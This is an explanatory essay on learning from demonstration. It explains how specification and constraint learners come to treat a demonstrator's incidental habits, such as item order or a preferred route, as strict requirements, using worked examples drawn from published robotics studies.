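# Learned goals that demand a demonstrator's incidental habits

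## What it means for a learned goal to demand too much

Learning from demonstration teaches a machine a task by performing the task for it. Ravichandar, Chernova and colleagues (2019) survey its use in robotics and contrast it with ordinary programming, which takes coding expertise and requires someone to specify each movement. Some methods copy the expert's actions, while others infer the expert's goal so that the machine can pursue it in a room where the furniture is arranged differently.

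A learner that has only a record of what a demonstrator did can mistake a habit for part of the goal. For example, someone who always lays the forks before the spoons, without caring about the order, leaves the same record as someone who insists on it. If the learner includes the order in the goal, it will reject solutions that are as good as the demonstrator's or better.

### The terms, at a dinner table

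In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021) had six people set a dinner table while keeping their hands away from a centrepiece. There were eight pieces to place: a large plate, a small plate, a bowl, a fork, a knife, a spoon, a glass and a mug. A motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the participants' wrists through 71 performances.

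Each of those recordings is a *demonstration*, an expert's recorded performance of a task, from which a system learns. It contains a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions in one performance. A state is the situation at one moment, and an action, such as putting down the bowl, leads to the next state.

A *specification* is a rule that sorts trajectories into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The trajectories it accepts are its *allowed set*. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) defines a specification as the set itself. For the dinner table, Shah and colleagues knew the true specification in advance. The wrists must always stay out of a zone around the centrepiece. Every piece the meal calls for must eventually be in place. The small plate must not go down until the large plate has, nor the bowl until the small plate has,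 because the three stack. Shah and colleagues wrote such rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about time, with operators for "always", "eventually" and "not until".

A *reward function* gives a numerical score to states, actions or trajectories, and an agent tries to maximize the total. For the table, it might award ten points for each piece in place and deduct one for every second. Scores can express degrees, which a yes-or-no rule cannot do directly. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give the example "run as fast as possible". *Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from demonstrations.

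A *constraint* forbids certain states or actions regardless of the reward. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) give the example of a general model of cars that includes speeds up to 500 km/h, and a road where the speed limit rules out anything above 100 km/h. At the dinner table, the forbidden zone around the centrepiece is a constraint.

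### Too strict, too loose, and both at once

Guenter, Hersch and colleagues (2007) observe in *Reinforcement learning for imitating constrained reaching movements* that a demonstrator shows some ways of doing a task and leaves out others. In *Using Causal Analysis to Learn Specifications from Task Demonstrations*, Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy (2019) similarly note that people who demonstrate a movement rarely mean that one trajectory alone, and that what they show belongs to a larger set of trajectories with features in common. Let $T$ be the set of trajectories that the true goal allows, and $L$ the set that the learned specification allows. The learner sees only a handful of trajectories in $T$ and has to guess the boundary of the set from them.

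*Over-specification* is the case where $L$ leaves out trajectories that belong to $T$. Setting the dinner table is a real example. Eight pieces can be placed in 40,320 orders, and the rule about plates and bowl allows 6,720 of them, the figure that Shah, Li and Shah (2019) give for the same task in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*. One version of the 2021 learner, trained on all 71 demonstrations, chose a formula that also required the fork to precede the spoon, which nobody had intended. Only four demonstrations broke that rule. When all eight pieces are in play, it halves the number of acceptable orders to 3,360. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) states that when the data fit both a stricter and a looser formula, the stricter one gets the higher likelihood. Shah, Kamath and colleagues remark that extra orderings over-constrain the problem without leading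 to incorrect behaviour. Every order this formula accepts is indeed a good one, but it rejects the other 3,360 good orders.

The opposite error is a specification that accepts too much, so that $L$ contains trajectories outside $T$. This error occurred on the same table in the 2019 planning study, where the learner had formed a belief over 25 candidate formulas from 30 demonstrations. The most probable formula lacked one of the true ordering rules. A robot arm that planned by that formula alone violated the rule in 8 of 20 physical runs, and a simulated arm violated it in 10,080 of 20,000 runs.

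A learned goal can be too strict and too loose at the same time, because the set of orders it accepts need not contain the true set or fall inside it. Suppose a learner picks up "large plate before small plate", misses the rule about the bowl, and adds "fork before spoon". Its formula accepts 10,080 orders, of which 3,360 are right and 6,720 are wrong because the bowl goes down too early. It rejects the other 3,360 right orders because they place the spoon before the fork. The learned set is 50% larger than the true one, but it still over-specifies. Neither the size of the allowed set nor the number of clauses is enough to tell whether a specification is too strict, so someone has to check whether it excludes particular good trajectories.

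Guarding against a goal that demands too little can also produce one that demands too much. When Shah, Li and Shah had the planner weigh all 25 formulas by their probability, it broke a true rule in only 3 of 20,000 simulated runs, but it used just 1,962 different orders. A planner that kept only the three most probable formulas used 4,882 orders and broke a rule 13 times. The planners choose partly at random, so the counts only roughly measure the range of orders each one treated as acceptable. But the direction makes sense, because an agent that tries to satisfy every rule it has not dismissed will follow some that the task does not require.

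### What the missing trajectories cost

A table set in one of 1,962 correct orders is as well set as a table set in one of 6,720. Losing options does no harm by itself. The harm comes when the best option is among those lost, and whether it is depends on the surroundings as well as on the specification. Write $F_E$ for the trajectories that are physically possible in surroundings $E$, and $V$ for how good a trajectory really is. The cost of the learned specification is then

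$$\text{cost}(E) = \max_{\xi \in T \cap F_E} V(\xi) \; - \max_{\xi \in L \cap F_E} V(\xi)$$

that is, the value of the best trajectory the true goal allows, minus the value of the best trajectory the learned specification allows.

In an invented example, a robot carries the pieces in from the kitchen, and the value of a performance is 100 minus the seconds it takes. The demonstrator always walked round the left side of the table but does not mind which side anyone takes. The robot has learned "go round the left side" as a requirement. Later, someone moves a sideboard into the left-hand gap.

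| Surroundings | Value by the left | Value by the right | Best under the true goal | Best under the learned specification | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room as demonstrated | 60 | 55 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Sideboard in the left-hand gap | 10 | 55 | 55 | 10 | 45 |

A robot with the faulty goal performs perfectly in the first room because the left side is quicker, so a test there would not reveal the error. More demonstrations in that room would not help, since a sensible demonstrator would keep going left. In the second room, the robot loses 45 points by following the same goal. If the sideboard closed the gap completely, no trajectory would satisfy the learned specification, and the robot could not set the table.

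The formula can mislead when a learned specification is too loose in some ways and too strict in others. If it also permitted a quick reach across the centrepiece, the second term could exceed the first, giving a negative loss even though the robot did something unacceptable. To isolate the loss from strictness, the second maximum should run only over trajectories that both specifications allow.

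*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) contains a close parallel. It considers a driver who steers through a forest without hitting trees, and a learner that infers from the drives where a car must not be. The paper proves that, under idealised conditions, the learner forbids both the trees and every state from which that car, with its particular steering and brakes, could no longer avoid one. The extra prohibition doesn't change the best ways of driving that car. A more agile car could still swerve from some of those states, so for that car the learned constraint is overly conservative. This conclusion rests on the derivation, since the experiments compare the shapes of the forbidden regions for two simulated vehicles but don't measure the loss to the agile car. The learner has absorbed a limitation of the car rather than a habit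 of the driver, but the pattern is the same as in the sideboard example, with a change of vehicle in place of a change of room.

Faults in a learned reward can likewise stay hidden until the surroundings change. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning on a small grid world in which an agent had to reach a charging tile without touching lava. The learned reward produced correct behaviour on the original grid, but when they removed one charging tile, the highest-scoring path ran through the lava. In this case the reward demanded too little, since it did not rule out touching lava.

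### Copying a habit and requiring it

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and a policy trained to copy the expert will go round the left side of the table because the expert did. This will waste time in the room with the sideboard, but nothing in the policy marks the right side as bad. If its owner lets it practise with a reward for speed, it can learn to go round the right side instead.

Once the left side is part of the goal, the robot scores every trip round the right as a failure, including the trips that would have shown it the quicker way, so practice makes it better at squeezing past the sideboard. The formula's second term is the best that any optimiser could achieve within $L$, so any trajectory a planner finds there falls short of the true optimum by at least the difference between the formula's two terms. In the example, a mediocre planner might take 95 seconds and a superb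 one 90, when the trip could be done in 45. Qadri and colleagues also assume perfect optimisation. They compare the best policy under one constraint with the best policy under another, and the agile car still comes out too cautious. A sloppy optimiser can even do better than a good one if it breaks the rule by accident.

Learning a demonstrator's incidental habits as part of a goal undercuts one of the main reasons for learning goals. Shah, Kamath and colleagues point out that human apprentices can tell whether someone has done a job properly long before they can do it themselves. They argue that a robot with that ability could try methods no demonstrator had shown. But the robot has to judge those methods correctly, and a robot that has learned the habit as a requirement will reject any method that omits it.

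A reward function can require a habit less rigidly than a specification does. Suppose the learned reward subtracts 20 points for using the right side and is otherwise accurate. With the sideboard in place, the right side still scores 35 and the left only 10, so the robot switches to the right. If the left were only moderately slow and worth 40, the robot would stay there and lose 15 points, because the right side is actually worth 55. The robot can never lose more than 20 points because of this penalty, whereas an absolute prohibition puts no such limit on the loss.

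### Habits, and how to recognise one

An *incidental habit* is a regularity in the demonstrations whose absence the demonstrator would not mind. Most of those that matter for machines concern one of four things:

- **Route**: which side of the table the expert walks round, or which way a hand moves past a glass.
- **Speed**: how fast the expert works. If no recorded drive exceeds 100 km/h, the reason may be the law, the engine or a driver in no hurry.
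- **Order**: which step comes first where either could, as with the fork and the spoon.
- **Style**: the manner of doing a step, such as which hand the expert uses or how the expert holds a plate.

These kinds overlap (a cautious person moves more slowly and also takes a wider path), but each requires different evidence, and a method that detects one may miss another.

Roboticists have long known this problem as "what to imitate". In *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn give the example of someone who opens a container to get at the chocolate inside. They ask whether an imitator must unwrap the paper without tearing it or can open the container in any way. They answer that this depends on how similarity is measured. Only the actions count if the measure ignores states, whereas every way of opening the container is equivalent if the measure includes only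 the end result. The demonstration doesn't determine which measure to use. *What to imitate?* (2009), a part introduction in a volume on imitation, places the question among the big five problems in the study of social learning.

An early and influential approach was to look for what stays the same across demonstrations. In *Discovering optimal imitation strategies*, Billard, Epars and colleagues (2004) treated the features that appear most often as the relevant ones. Their demonstrator moved coloured boxes, and the system worked out whether the goal was to move a particular box, move it in a particular direction or use a particular hand. In *Robot Programming by Demonstration*, Billard, Calinon and colleagues (2008) describe a common version of this approach, in which the task is demonstrated several times under slightly different conditions and the robot learns what does not change.

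Inferring that a feature matters because it stays constant works when the demonstrator is deliberately teaching. In the 2004 experiments, the demonstrator repeated each task five times to make the interesting feature stand out. People who are doing their jobs do not arrange their behaviour for a learner's benefit, and their habits also stay the same from one performance to the next. For example, 67 of 71 performances were consistent with the fork coming before the spoon. Constancy is decent evidence that a feature matters, but it can also result from a strong habit.

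A better test is whether the demonstrator would object if a feature changed and everything else stayed the same. The demonstrator wouldn't mind if the fork and the spoon were swapped, but would object if the bowl were put down before the plates that belong under it. Everything else has to stay the same because the objection may be to a side effect of the change. A waiter may object to a robot that carries soup at twice the usual speed, but if the objection is to the spilling, a robot that can go fast without spilling has broken no rule.

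The test refers to a particular person, so its result can vary between demonstrators. Angelov and colleagues had demonstrators guide a robot arm with a pepper shaker across a cluttered table, each in an assigned role. The "careful" type avoided going near any object, the "normal" type avoided only cups, and the "aggressive" type took the shortest path. A path that passes close to a plate is a violation for the first type but acceptable for the other two. A demonstrator may also insist on a step that looks pointless, since people pass on steps that serve no visible purpose and learners copy them (psychologists call this over-imitation).

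## Why the tightest formula that fits the demonstrations wins

Many specifications fit any set of demonstrations, from "do anything" to "do exactly what this person did", so a learner needs a way to rank them. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues presented a method at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2018 that ranks them with one short score. A theorem in the paper shows why using this score makes a demonstrator's habits part of the learned goal.

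### Scoring a specification against chance

The method assumes a world with finitely many states and actions, and takes as given the probability that each action leads to each next state. All trajectories have the same length, and a specification $\varphi$ is a set of trajectories. The learner has $N$ demonstrations and a *hypothesis class*, the set of specifications it can choose from. It searches this class for the specification that the demonstrations make most probable.

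Two numbers describe each candidate formula $\varphi$. The success rate $p$ is the share of demonstrations that satisfy $\varphi$, which estimates how often the demonstrator achieves $\varphi$ in general. The *random baseline* $q$ is the probability that an agent acting at random would satisfy $\varphi$.

To turn these numbers into a probability, the learner needs a model of how someone with the goal $\varphi$ behaves. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy, which says to pick the distribution that matches the known facts and assumes as little as possible beyond them. The only known fact here is that the demonstrator satisfies $\varphi$ with probability $p$. If $r(\xi)$ is the probability that the random agent produces the trajectory $\xi$, the model works out as

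$$\Pr(\xi \mid \varphi) = r(\xi) \times \begin{cases} p/q & \text{if } \varphi \text{ accepts } \xi \\ (1-p)/(1-q) & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

The model starts with the random agent's behaviour, scales up the probabilities of the acceptable trajectories until they add up to $p$, and scales down the rest until they add up to $1-p$. Within each group, the relative probabilities stay the same. The model therefore describes a demonstrator who pursues a goal but otherwise acts at random.

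The probability of all the demonstrations together is the product of $N$ such terms. The factor $r(\xi)$ is the same for every specification, so it drops out of any comparison. Taking logarithms and dividing by $N$ leaves the score per demonstration:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability $p$ and one with probability $q$. It measures, in nats, how much evidence an average demonstration gives that the demonstrator was not acting at random. Each extra nat in the total score multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.7. The score is zero when $p = q$ and grows as they move apart.

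The method rules out any candidate with $p < q$, because a specification that the demonstrator violates more often than chance would also get a high divergence. It gives all the other candidates the same prior probability, so it does not favour a short formula over a long one.

The comparison with chance matters because, as Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) point out in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, a formula that permits everything explains nothing, since random behaviour always satisfies it just as observed behaviour does. When a specification accepts every demonstration, $p = 1$ and the score reduces to $\ln(1/q)$, so specifications that are harder to satisfy by chance score higher. "Do anything" has $q = 1$ and scores zero.

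### The theorem, and a cup and a napkin

Theorem 1 in the 2018 paper concerns nested specifications, where each allowed set lies inside the next. If they all accept the same demonstrations, the smallest set has the highest score. This is because adding trajectories to a set can't lower the chance that a random agent lands in it, so $q$ never falls as the sets grow. The success rate $p$ is the same for all of them, so the score falls as $q$ rises towards $p$.

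Adding a habit to the true goal as an extra clause limits the allowed trajectories to the good ones that also show the habit. If the expert always shows the habit, both specifications accept the same demonstrations, so by the theorem the one with the habit scores at least as high. It scores strictly higher whenever a random agent could satisfy the true goal without showing the habit. A learner that uses this score will therefore add every such habit that its hypothesis class allows.

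Suppose, as an invented example, that the true rule for setting a table is "plate before bowl", and the demonstrator also puts the cup down before the napkin without caring about it. An agent that places the four things in random order gets the plate and bowl right half the time, so $q = 1/2$. It gets both pairs in the demonstrator's order a quarter of the time, so adding the habit makes $q = 1/4$. Each demonstration that shows the habit therefore favours the stricter formula by a factor of two. After 20 such demonstrations, the odds are $2^{20}$ to 1, or about a million to 1, in favour of the wrong formula.

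A few demonstrations that break the habit are not enough to make the learner choose the true rule. The table shows results for cases where all 20 demonstrations obey "plate before bowl" but only some place the cup first.

| Demonstrations with the cup first | Score of the true rule (nats) | Score with the habit added (nats) | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 1,048,576 to 1 for the habit |
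| 19 of 20 | 0.693 | 1.133 | about 6,600 to 1 for the habit |
| 18 of 20 | 0.693 | 0.951 | about 175 to 1 for the habit |
| 17 of 20 | 0.693 | 0.799 | about 8 to 1 for the habit |
| 16 of 20 | 0.693 | 0.666 | about 1.7 to 1 for the true rule |

Two recordings out of 20 that show a competent person putting the napkin down first don't rule out the stricter formula, because the learner estimates $p$ from the same recordings. It sets $p$ to 0.9 for the stricter formula, which the other 18 satisfy, and so treats the demonstrator as someone who wants the cup first and fails one time in ten. This tolerance is deliberate. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues count it as an advantage over methods that learn formulas from examples and cannot handle errors in them. But it also makes the learner treat recordings that show a rule is optional as mistakes.

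More data from the same person makes the problem worse. Each demonstration with the cup first doubles the odds in favour of the wrong formula, so 40 of them would favour it by about a trillion to one. Any simplicity prior (a preference, set in advance, for shorter specifications) has to outweigh odds that grow exponentially with the number of demonstrations. Unusual habits also shift the odds more than ordinary ones. If a random agent that got the plate and bowl right would show a particular flourish only one time in 50, every demonstration that contains the flourish multiplies the odds by 50 instead of two.

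### Why no habit crept into the gridworld

The success of the paper's own experiment needs explaining. A robot on a grid already had instructions to reach a yellow charging tile and avoid red lava tiles, but it lacked the rule that after stepping on a blue water tile, it had to dry off on a brown tile before recharging. A human operator gave five demonstrations to convey the missing rule, and the learner searched 930 candidate formulas for it.

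The search starts from "false", the specification that accepts nothing, and moves step by step towards looser ones. By Theorem 1, a formula cannot win if one of its immediate, stricter neighbours accepts just as many demonstrations, so the program skips such formulas without computing their random baselines. Each baseline takes about 0.4 seconds to compute. The program needed 172 of them, or 18% of the class, and finished in about 95 seconds. It returned the correct rule: whenever the robot is on yellow and has at some time been on blue, it must not have been on blue since it was last on brown.

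One possible explanation is that the candidates had no means of expressing a habit. Each was a single statement, beginning with "always" or "at some time", about the four tile colours. Such a formula cannot mention a position on the grid, so it cannot distinguish a route along the top from a route along the bottom if the tiles have the same colours. It has no clock either, so it can't set a time limit. For habits of route and pace, this explanation holds up just from reading the grammar. (The grammar as printed does not quite generate the winning formula, which has "at some time on blue" nested inside it, so the class that the program searched was probably a little wider.)

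The explanation works less well for habits that involve colours. The grammar could express "step on brown at some time", which wrongly rejects a robot that stays dry and goes straight to the charger. Either variety in the demonstrations or a higher random baseline than the true rule's must have kept such formulas from winning. The limit to one added statement also helped. The class had no general way to combine the drying rule with a second, independent clause, so in most cases a habit could only have replaced the rule. Theorem 1 covers the choice between the habit and the rule only if one of their allowed sets lies inside the other.

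Widening the language would remove this protection. If the grammar had a fifth colour for the left half of the grid and room for a second clause, it could express the rule "never enter the left half". If all five demonstrations kept to the right half, and half of the random trajectories that obey the real rules did too, the odds in favour of that extra rule would be $2^5$, or 32 to 1. The paper reports no such run. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues objected that the method scores only the candidates in a hand-prepared pool, so its performance depends heavily on the pool. The same reviewer called the test toy-sized. The version under review used even smaller pools, with 127 candidates in each of two diagrams.

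A hand-made pool is a safeguard when its designer knows which features could matter, but the designer has then done part of the learner's job of telling requirements from habits.

### What a random agent fails to explain

The random agent is a weak standard of comparison because its behaviour is almost entirely aimless. A specification scores higher for capturing any way the demonstrations differ from that behaviour, whether the difference comes from the goal or from the demonstrator's skill, caution or habits.

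A demonstrator's skill alone can lead a learner to infer too strict a goal. Suppose a robot in a long corridor can step left or right and has to reach a door three steps to the right within nine steps. An expert takes exactly three steps every time because that is the fastest route, not because of a three-step deadline. A random agent reaches the door within nine steps with probability 176/512, about 0.34, and within three steps with probability 1/8. Each demonstration therefore multiplies the odds of "arrive within three steps" over the true goal by 2.75. Starting from even odds, five demonstrations raise them to about 157 to 1.

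Kasenberg and Scheutz had used the same standard of comparison a year earlier, but with a more gradual measure of failure. Their *violation cost* is the smallest number of time steps one would have to remove from a trajectory for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. A formula's score is the demonstrator's violation cost minus that of a random agent, so lower is better. Formula length is a second objective. They searched with genetic programming, which combines and mutates candidate formulas over many generations, and kept every formula that no other beat on both objectives.

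They tested two versions of the score in two small worlds. In the first world, the demonstrator wanted a "good" state to hold always, but the action "try" brought it about only 1% of the time. A score based on the states that actually occurred rated the correct formula the same as "always false", which accepts no trajectory and is therefore the tightest formula possible. The two formulas were also the same length, and in 18 of 20 runs the search returned only "always false". A score based on the actions that the demonstrator chose found the correct formula in all 20 runs. The failure came from bad luck rather than habit, because a demonstrator who tries hard and nearly always fails visits much the same states as a random agent.

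The second world had a vacuum-cleaning robot with a small battery, and the rule behind the demonstrations was "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". The search never recovered this rule. With both versions of the score, it returned "the room is always clean" and "the room always eventually becomes clean" in all 20 runs. These formulas require a clean room but not vacuuming, which is the reverse of over-specification. This is weak evidence that the approach resists habits, though, because the demonstrator did not vacuum consistently and stopped twice to recharge. The formula with the best score under both versions did include vacuuming. It required that at every moment, either the robot has just vacuumed or the room is about to be clean. It was longer and turned up in only two runs of each version. The comparison with a random agent still favoured a description of how the demonstrator worked,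 while the preference for short formulas kept simpler ones on the list as well.

### Replacing the random agent with a planner

An obvious improvement is to compare the demonstrations with what a competent agent with the candidate goal would do. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) take a step in this direction in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*. They wanted to fix a different fault in the 2018 model, which lets the imagined demonstrator act as if it knew the future. If wind can blow an agent off course, for example, the older model doesn't predict that the agent will correct its path after a slip.

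The newer model works backwards from the end of the task. A finished trajectory is worth $\theta$ if it satisfies the specification and zero otherwise. The value of an action is the average value of the situations it may lead to. The imagined agent picks actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their value. The number $\theta$ sets how strongly the agent pursues the goal, and the learner tunes it until the agent succeeds as often as the demonstrator did.

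In one failed demonstration, wind spoiled an attempt to recharge while avoiding lava. The newer model rated that full task more than three times as likely as recharging alone or avoiding lava alone, while the 2018 model ranked the full task last. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compared eight specifications in a larger test with six demonstrations, one of which failed. The scores are natural logarithms of the likelihood relative to "anything goes".

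| Specification | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Anything goes | 0 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three rules | 27 |

"Avoid lava" scores far lower than "anything goes", and "avoid lava and recharge" scores slightly lower than "recharge", even though the first formula in each pair is stricter. If all six paths stayed out of the lava, as the description suggests, the stricter formula would have ranked higher in both cases under the 2018 theorem. The ranking probably reversed because someone who only wanted to avoid lava would keep well away from it, and the demonstrators went past it to get to the charger. With a planner in the model, a stricter formula has to predict what the demonstrator did, not just be hard to satisfy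 by accident.

The tightest specification in the table still won, beating the runner-up by 12 nats, or about 160,000 to 1. It was also the true specification in this test. All the candidates consisted of parts of the true task, so the experiment could not have revealed a demonstrator's habit being learned as part of the goal.

The planner also changes nothing in the large class of tasks where every action has a certain outcome. The 2019 model then gives the same probabilities as the 2018 model, so Theorem 1 applies again. The odds for the cup and napkin are still a million to one. The factor for the corridor is still 2.75, because the imagined agent is competent but not efficient. Asked to reach the door within nine steps, it spreads its choices over all the ways of doing so and arrives in three steps only 4 times in 11. Danger along the way would change this. In the 2018 paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte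 and colleagues remark that an agent whose only task is to win a race will run as fast as it can if every moment brings some risk of losing. The plain goal then already explains the expert's haste, so the learner has less need of a deadline to explain it. With or without risk, the plain goal does not explain a habit that has no bearing on success, such as the order of cup and napkin.

A planner can also draw a learner's attention to habits that take the expert extra effort. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021), the learner looks for moments where the demonstrator's choice is surprising for someone with the candidate goal. In one example, an agent slips into water and then detours to a drying tile instead of going straight to the charger. The algorithm marks the direct path as a failure and searches for a small specification that rejects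 it. It recovered most of the drying rule from one or two demonstrations. But it would also turn a pointless detour into a rule, since a demonstrator who always went the long way round out of habit would look just as surprising. The paper also acknowledges that when two tasks lead to nearly the same behaviour in a given setting, demonstrations there cannot distinguish them without strong prior assumptions or outside information.

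### Learning from successes alone

These methods model the demonstrator differently, but they all learn only from people trying to do the task properly. Nobody labels a trajectory as unacceptable, or an unusual one as fine. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that this kind of evidence inherently limits what a learner can infer. He studied language learners who hear only grammatical sentences, but the argument also applies to tasks.

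Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, explains the reasoning. The learner sees an endless stream of acceptable examples that includes every acceptable example at least once, and it guesses the goal after each one. It succeeds if it eventually reaches the right guess and never changes it. Suppose the possible goals are "finish within one minute", "finish within two minutes" and so on without end, plus "take as long as you like". To defeat the learner, a teacher shows performances of up to a minute until the learner guesses the one-minute limit, then adds longer ones until it guesses two minutes, and continues this way. If the learner keeps revising its guess forever, it has been watching examples of "take as long as you like" without ever settling on that goal. If it stops revising, the teacher can keep to a goal that the learner has failed to name. Either way, there is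 a goal in the collection that it cannot learn.

The result holds for every possible learner, and Johnson corrects several writers who thought a suitable bias or strategy would avoid it. He also stresses that the difficulty comes from how the candidate goals relate to one another. A single goal can be arbitrarily complicated without causing the difficulty, and an infinite collection of goals is easy to learn if no two of them share an example.

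Gold's argument also explains why preferring tight specifications makes sense. A learner that guesses too loosely can't correct itself from acceptable examples, since they all fit its guess, while one that guesses too tightly can recover as soon as an acceptable example falls outside its guess. With a finite hypothesis class, such as the 930 formulas of the gridworld, always choosing a smallest set that fits will lead to the true goal, provided that every acceptable trajectory eventually appears. Demonstrations are poorer evidence than the stream of examples Gold assumed, because an expert's habits can keep some acceptable trajectories from ever appearing. For example, the trajectory with the napkin first is acceptable, but someone who always starts with the cup will never produce it.

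The tightest fit is useless without a further restriction. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) observe in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* that the smallest set containing all the examples is just the examples themselves, while the most concise formula that fits them is "true". They look for a tight formula within a size limit. Another option is to make fewer regularities compulsory. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) aims to learn both a task and the demonstrator's preferences about how to do it, which it represents as probabilities over trajectories. The learner could then treat putting the cup first as the more likely order without requiring it.

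Judgements on particular trajectories provide information that demonstrations lack. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, built a learner that keeps all the formulas consistent with the evidence so far, finds a trajectory on which two of them disagree, and asks a teacher whether it is acceptable. Each answer eliminates at least one formula. Starting from ten labelled trajectories, the learner identified all 36 target formulas from up to 5.1 million candidates when it compared every rival. Where any sequence of events was possible, this took an average of 6.2 further questions. The teacher was a program that knew the target and made no mistakes, so the figures show how informative correct labels are, not how well people would supply them. Vazquez-Chanlatte et al. (2025), in *Learning Automata from Demonstrations, Examples, and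 Natural Language*, supplement expert demonstrations with a large language model's answers to such questions, and report that the learner then needs much less data. If the demonstrator in the invented table example says it is fine to put the napkin down before the cup, that one answer rules out the formula that 20 demonstrations had favoured by a million to one.

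## Constraints and rewards that penalise what the expert did not do

*Inverse constraint learning* replaces the random agent with one that pursues a known reward, such as reaching a destination in as few steps as possible. The learner works out how this agent would behave if nothing were forbidden and compares that with what the expert did. If the agent would repeatedly cross a patch of floor that the expert always walks round, the learner infers that the patch is off limits.

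It is reasonable to infer that something is forbidden when the expert gave something up to avoid it. A person who walks 20 extra metres on every trip to avoid a patch of floor probably has a reason. But if the avoided route is no shorter than the one the expert took, habit explains the avoidance just as well, and several methods that learn from demonstrations still infer a ban.

### Choosing the ban that explains the most

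Scobee and Sastry made the inference precise with a model of an expert who usually, but not always, picks trajectories with high rewards. Let $R(\xi)$ be the total reward of a trajectory $\xi$, and $C$ the set of forbidden states and actions. The probability that the expert produces $\xi$ is then

$$P_C(\xi) = \begin{cases} e^{R(\xi)}/Z(C) & \text{if } C \text{ permits } \xi \\ 0 & \text{if it does not,} \end{cases}$$

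where $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all permitted trajectories. A new ban shrinks $Z(C)$, which raises the probability of everything still permitted. If the trajectories it removes had a combined probability of $m$, each remaining one becomes $1/(1-m)$ times as likely. The best ban is therefore the one that removes the most expected behaviour without ruling out a demonstration.

Scobee and Sastry point out that a learner free to forbid any combination of states and actions will forbid every one missing from the demonstrations, which is again the tightest fit to them. One remedy is to penalise each ban, as in the version of their objective in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024). But the number of possible sets of bans to compare grows exponentially with the number of states, actions and features.

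The method instead adds bans one at a time. Each candidate forbids a single state, action or feature, and each round picks the candidate that rules out the most of the behaviour the model still expects. The procedure stops when the next ban would reduce the KL divergence between the demonstrated and predicted trajectories by no more than a set threshold, which was 0.1 in the main experiments. After $i$ rounds, the chosen bans remove at least $1-((i-1)/i)^i$ of the probability that the best $i$ bans could have removed. That fraction is never less than 63%, but the guarantee covers only how much of the demonstrator's avoidance the bans explain, not whether the demonstrator was actually bound by them.

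In a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the method found the bans that shaped the agents' behaviour. It missed a ban on moving up and to the left, a move that an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely make anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model fitted the data closely but had a high rate of false bans. Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. The method detected the obstacle but added three spurious squares, and a threshold low enough to cover the whole obstacle could have added more.

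*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extended the method to worlds where actions sometimes go wrong. In its grid test, the fifth inferred constraint was still real, but the sixth was false and lay on the edge of the area the demonstrator had covered.

### Two corridors and a habit

Suppose a porter carries trays from a kitchen to a hospital ward. Two corridors lead there, each ten steps long, and the porter always takes the left one out of habit. The reward is minus one per step. If we ignore dawdling and doubling back, an agent with this reward would use each corridor half the time. Forbidding a single square closes the right corridor, so that ban has $m = 1/2$ and doubles the probability of every demonstration. Over twenty trips, the demonstrations become about a million times more likely with the ban than without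 it, as with the cup and the napkin.

The stopping rule does not keep the learner from adopting the ban. If no demonstration violates a ban, adding it reduces the divergence by $-\ln(1-m)$, where $m$ is the share of expected behaviour it removes. Here the reduction is 0.69, about seven times the threshold of 0.1. At that threshold, the learner adopts any unviolated ban that removes more than 9.5% of the expected behaviour. Scobee and Sastry chose the KL divergence so that the threshold would not depend on the number of demonstrations, but this also means that the learner adopts the ban after a single trip.

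The next table keeps the left corridor at ten steps and varies the right one.

| Length of right corridor | Expected share of trips through it | Reduction in divergence | Does the learner ban it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 95% | 3.05 | Yes |
| 10 steps | 50% | 0.69 | Yes |
| 12 steps | 12% | 0.13 | Yes |
| 13 steps | 5% | 0.05 | No |

Only the 7-step case is decent evidence of a real ban, because there the porter passes up a shortcut on every trip. In the 12-step case, the porter goes left because it is quicker, but the learner still infers a ban on the right corridor because the model predicts a few more lapses than occur.

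While both corridors stay the same length, the ban doesn't make the robot's trips longer. If building work lengthens the left corridor to 16 steps, the robot takes 16 steps when it could take ten through the right corridor. At 40 steps, every trip is 30 steps longer than necessary. If something blocks the left corridor, the robot has no permitted route and leaves the trays in the kitchen, even though the right corridor is clear.

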